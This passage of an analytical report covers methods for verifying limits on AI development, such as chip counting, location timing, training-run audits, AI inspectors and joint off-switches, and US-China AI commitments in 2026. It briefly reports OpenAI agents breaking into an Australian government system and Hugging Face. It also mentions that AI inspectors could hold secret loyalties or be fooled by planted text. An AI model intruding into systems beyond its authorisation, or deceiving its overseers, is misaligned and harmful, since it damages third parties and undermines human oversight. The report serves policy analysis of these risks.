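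### Verification methods in 2026

Work on verifying limits on AI development has begun, but no country has yet used such methods to enforce a limit. Hendrycks and Khoja described the research in September 2025 as "early yet promising". Scher and colleagues at MIRI are more confident. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they judge that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, though new methods of AI development could undermine it.

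Governments could start counting chips at once. Scher and colleagues propose combining sales records, mandatory reports, spying, electricity data and whistleblowers. The count would be least reliable for chips that companies have already sold or smuggled. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world has AI chips equivalent to roughly 38 million H100s. Missing 1 percent of that capacity would mean missing the equivalent of about 380,000 H100s, enough to fill two average sites on Epoch AI's list. A gap that size may be tolerable if the aim is to stop a bid for dominance, but not if it is to stop every large training run.

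The technology for locating chips is also nearly ready. Nvidia announced optional software for this in December 2025. A chip that answers a server within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometers of it, because no signal travels faster than light. This timing check can't show what the chip is computing, and an owner with something to hide won't turn on optional software.

Inspectors have long checked nuclear and chemical plants on site, but neither the United States nor China has agreed to let the other into its AI data centers. Scher and colleagues would begin by giving inspectors continuing physical access to chips, and would add "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites. Inspectors would still miss any site that nobody suspected, and they can't tell what a rack of chips is doing by looking at it.

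Checking the computation itself is harder. Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed in 2023 that developers keep records of their training runs, which inspectors could test by rerunning segments of the training. If a developer had falsified 2 percent of the segments and inspectors reran 100 at random, they would have an 87 percent chance of finding at least one falsified segment. But this works only for chips that inspectors know about and training that developers declare. Scher and colleagues also want chips to contain tamper-resistant mechanisms that show whether the chips are training a model or running one, but engineers still have to develop these. Even a perfect mechanism could miss much of a recursion, because the AI systems doing the research are already trained, so their work would register only as running a model.

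AI inspectors that report only a verdict are the least developed of these methods. Both governments would have to trust the inspecting system, although whoever trained it might have given it secret loyalties. A developer could plant misleading text in its code to fool the inspector. If the system reported a violation without evidence, the accuser would struggle to justify sabotage and the accused could not disprove the verdict.

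A joint off-switch could stop chips from working unless both governments kept authorizing them. It would not work on older chips or ones that engineers had modified. In a crisis, either government might use it to shut down the other's AI industry. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote-shutdown features in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the features existed and said kill switches would help hackers. If Beijing objects to an American switch in chips it buys, it will probably insist on helping to design a joint one.

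Barnett and Scher use "Off Switch" more broadly, to mean all the technology, laws and institutions that governments would need to halt dangerous AI work. They rate the risk of war as high if states rely on threats of sabotage and low if they build an Off Switch. They treat how to move from threats to an Off Switch as an open research question, but suggest that believable promises not to attack, or a share of the benefits, might help. Both would reduce a rival's fear, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja rely on fear to get talks started.

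### What governments agreed in late 2026

The United States and China made their first AI commitments of the autumn during President Xi's state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, 2026. They agreed to hold a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with another round in or before November, and to set up a communication channel for incidents. The White House announced the results late on the last day in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives the wording of both governments' statements.

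Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the same two commitments. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but China's statement called it AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Neither country agreed to limit its AI projects or open them to inspection.

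Also in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing frontier AI development. He could slow his own company but not OpenAI or the Chinese developers, and the two governments' agreement included no slowdown.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On November 20 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He added that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. The agreement would extend Xi and President Biden's November 2024 statement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

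But Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the Shenzhen talks contained the agreement Bessent described. Trump said only that the two countries needed some "joint guardrails". China's broader call to keep AI under human control doesn't commit either country to any specific action. Even if both governments accept Bessent's version, it would limit how they use AI, not how they develop it.

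On November 30 the UK Prime Minister's Office said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The independent checks might develop into verification, but the compact is so far only a proposal.

### Fear of accidents or fear of sabotage

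The commitments look much more like a response to accidents than to threats of sabotage. Before the September summit, US and Chinese economic officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The published commitments don't mention access to data centers, limits on training or promises not to attack, at least one of which would probably have come up if threats of sabotage had been driving the talks.

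Recent events had given both governments reason to worry about accidents. The Straits Times' *What if an AI system started a war that no one wanted?* (2026) notes that news of an OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government system broke on the second day of Xi's visit. Bessent had been working on the incident channel the weekend before, so that news could not have inspired it. But OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face in July, and the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed American officials before that.

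Fear of sabotage may still have played some part. Stokes's remarks about striking Chinese data centers, and Hu Xijin's reply, came about three weeks before the summit, and either government may also have made threats in private. An incident channel is also useful partly because one country could mistake the other's runaway AI agents for a deliberate attack. Officials with that worry would fear both accidents and sabotage, but they would want to keep threats from being carried out by mistake, not use them to win inspections.

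Rivals can also reach agreements for other reasons. An article in War on the Rocks notes that arms control has been possible when relations were tense as well as good. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible. Rivals that used to rely on informal understandings may then sign agreements with little monitoring, to protect themselves if things change. Those that expect cheating may risk an agreement with intensive inspections. A new leader in Washington or Beijing might therefore help verification as much as another year of threats would.

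Bessent told CNBC that the Shenzhen understanding had "nothing to do with competition" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). Hendrycks and Khoja's argument requires a deal that does restrain competition. The clearest evidence for it would be a government opening a frontier AI project to its rival's inspectors in return for the rival's promise not to sabotage the project. Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly offered this.
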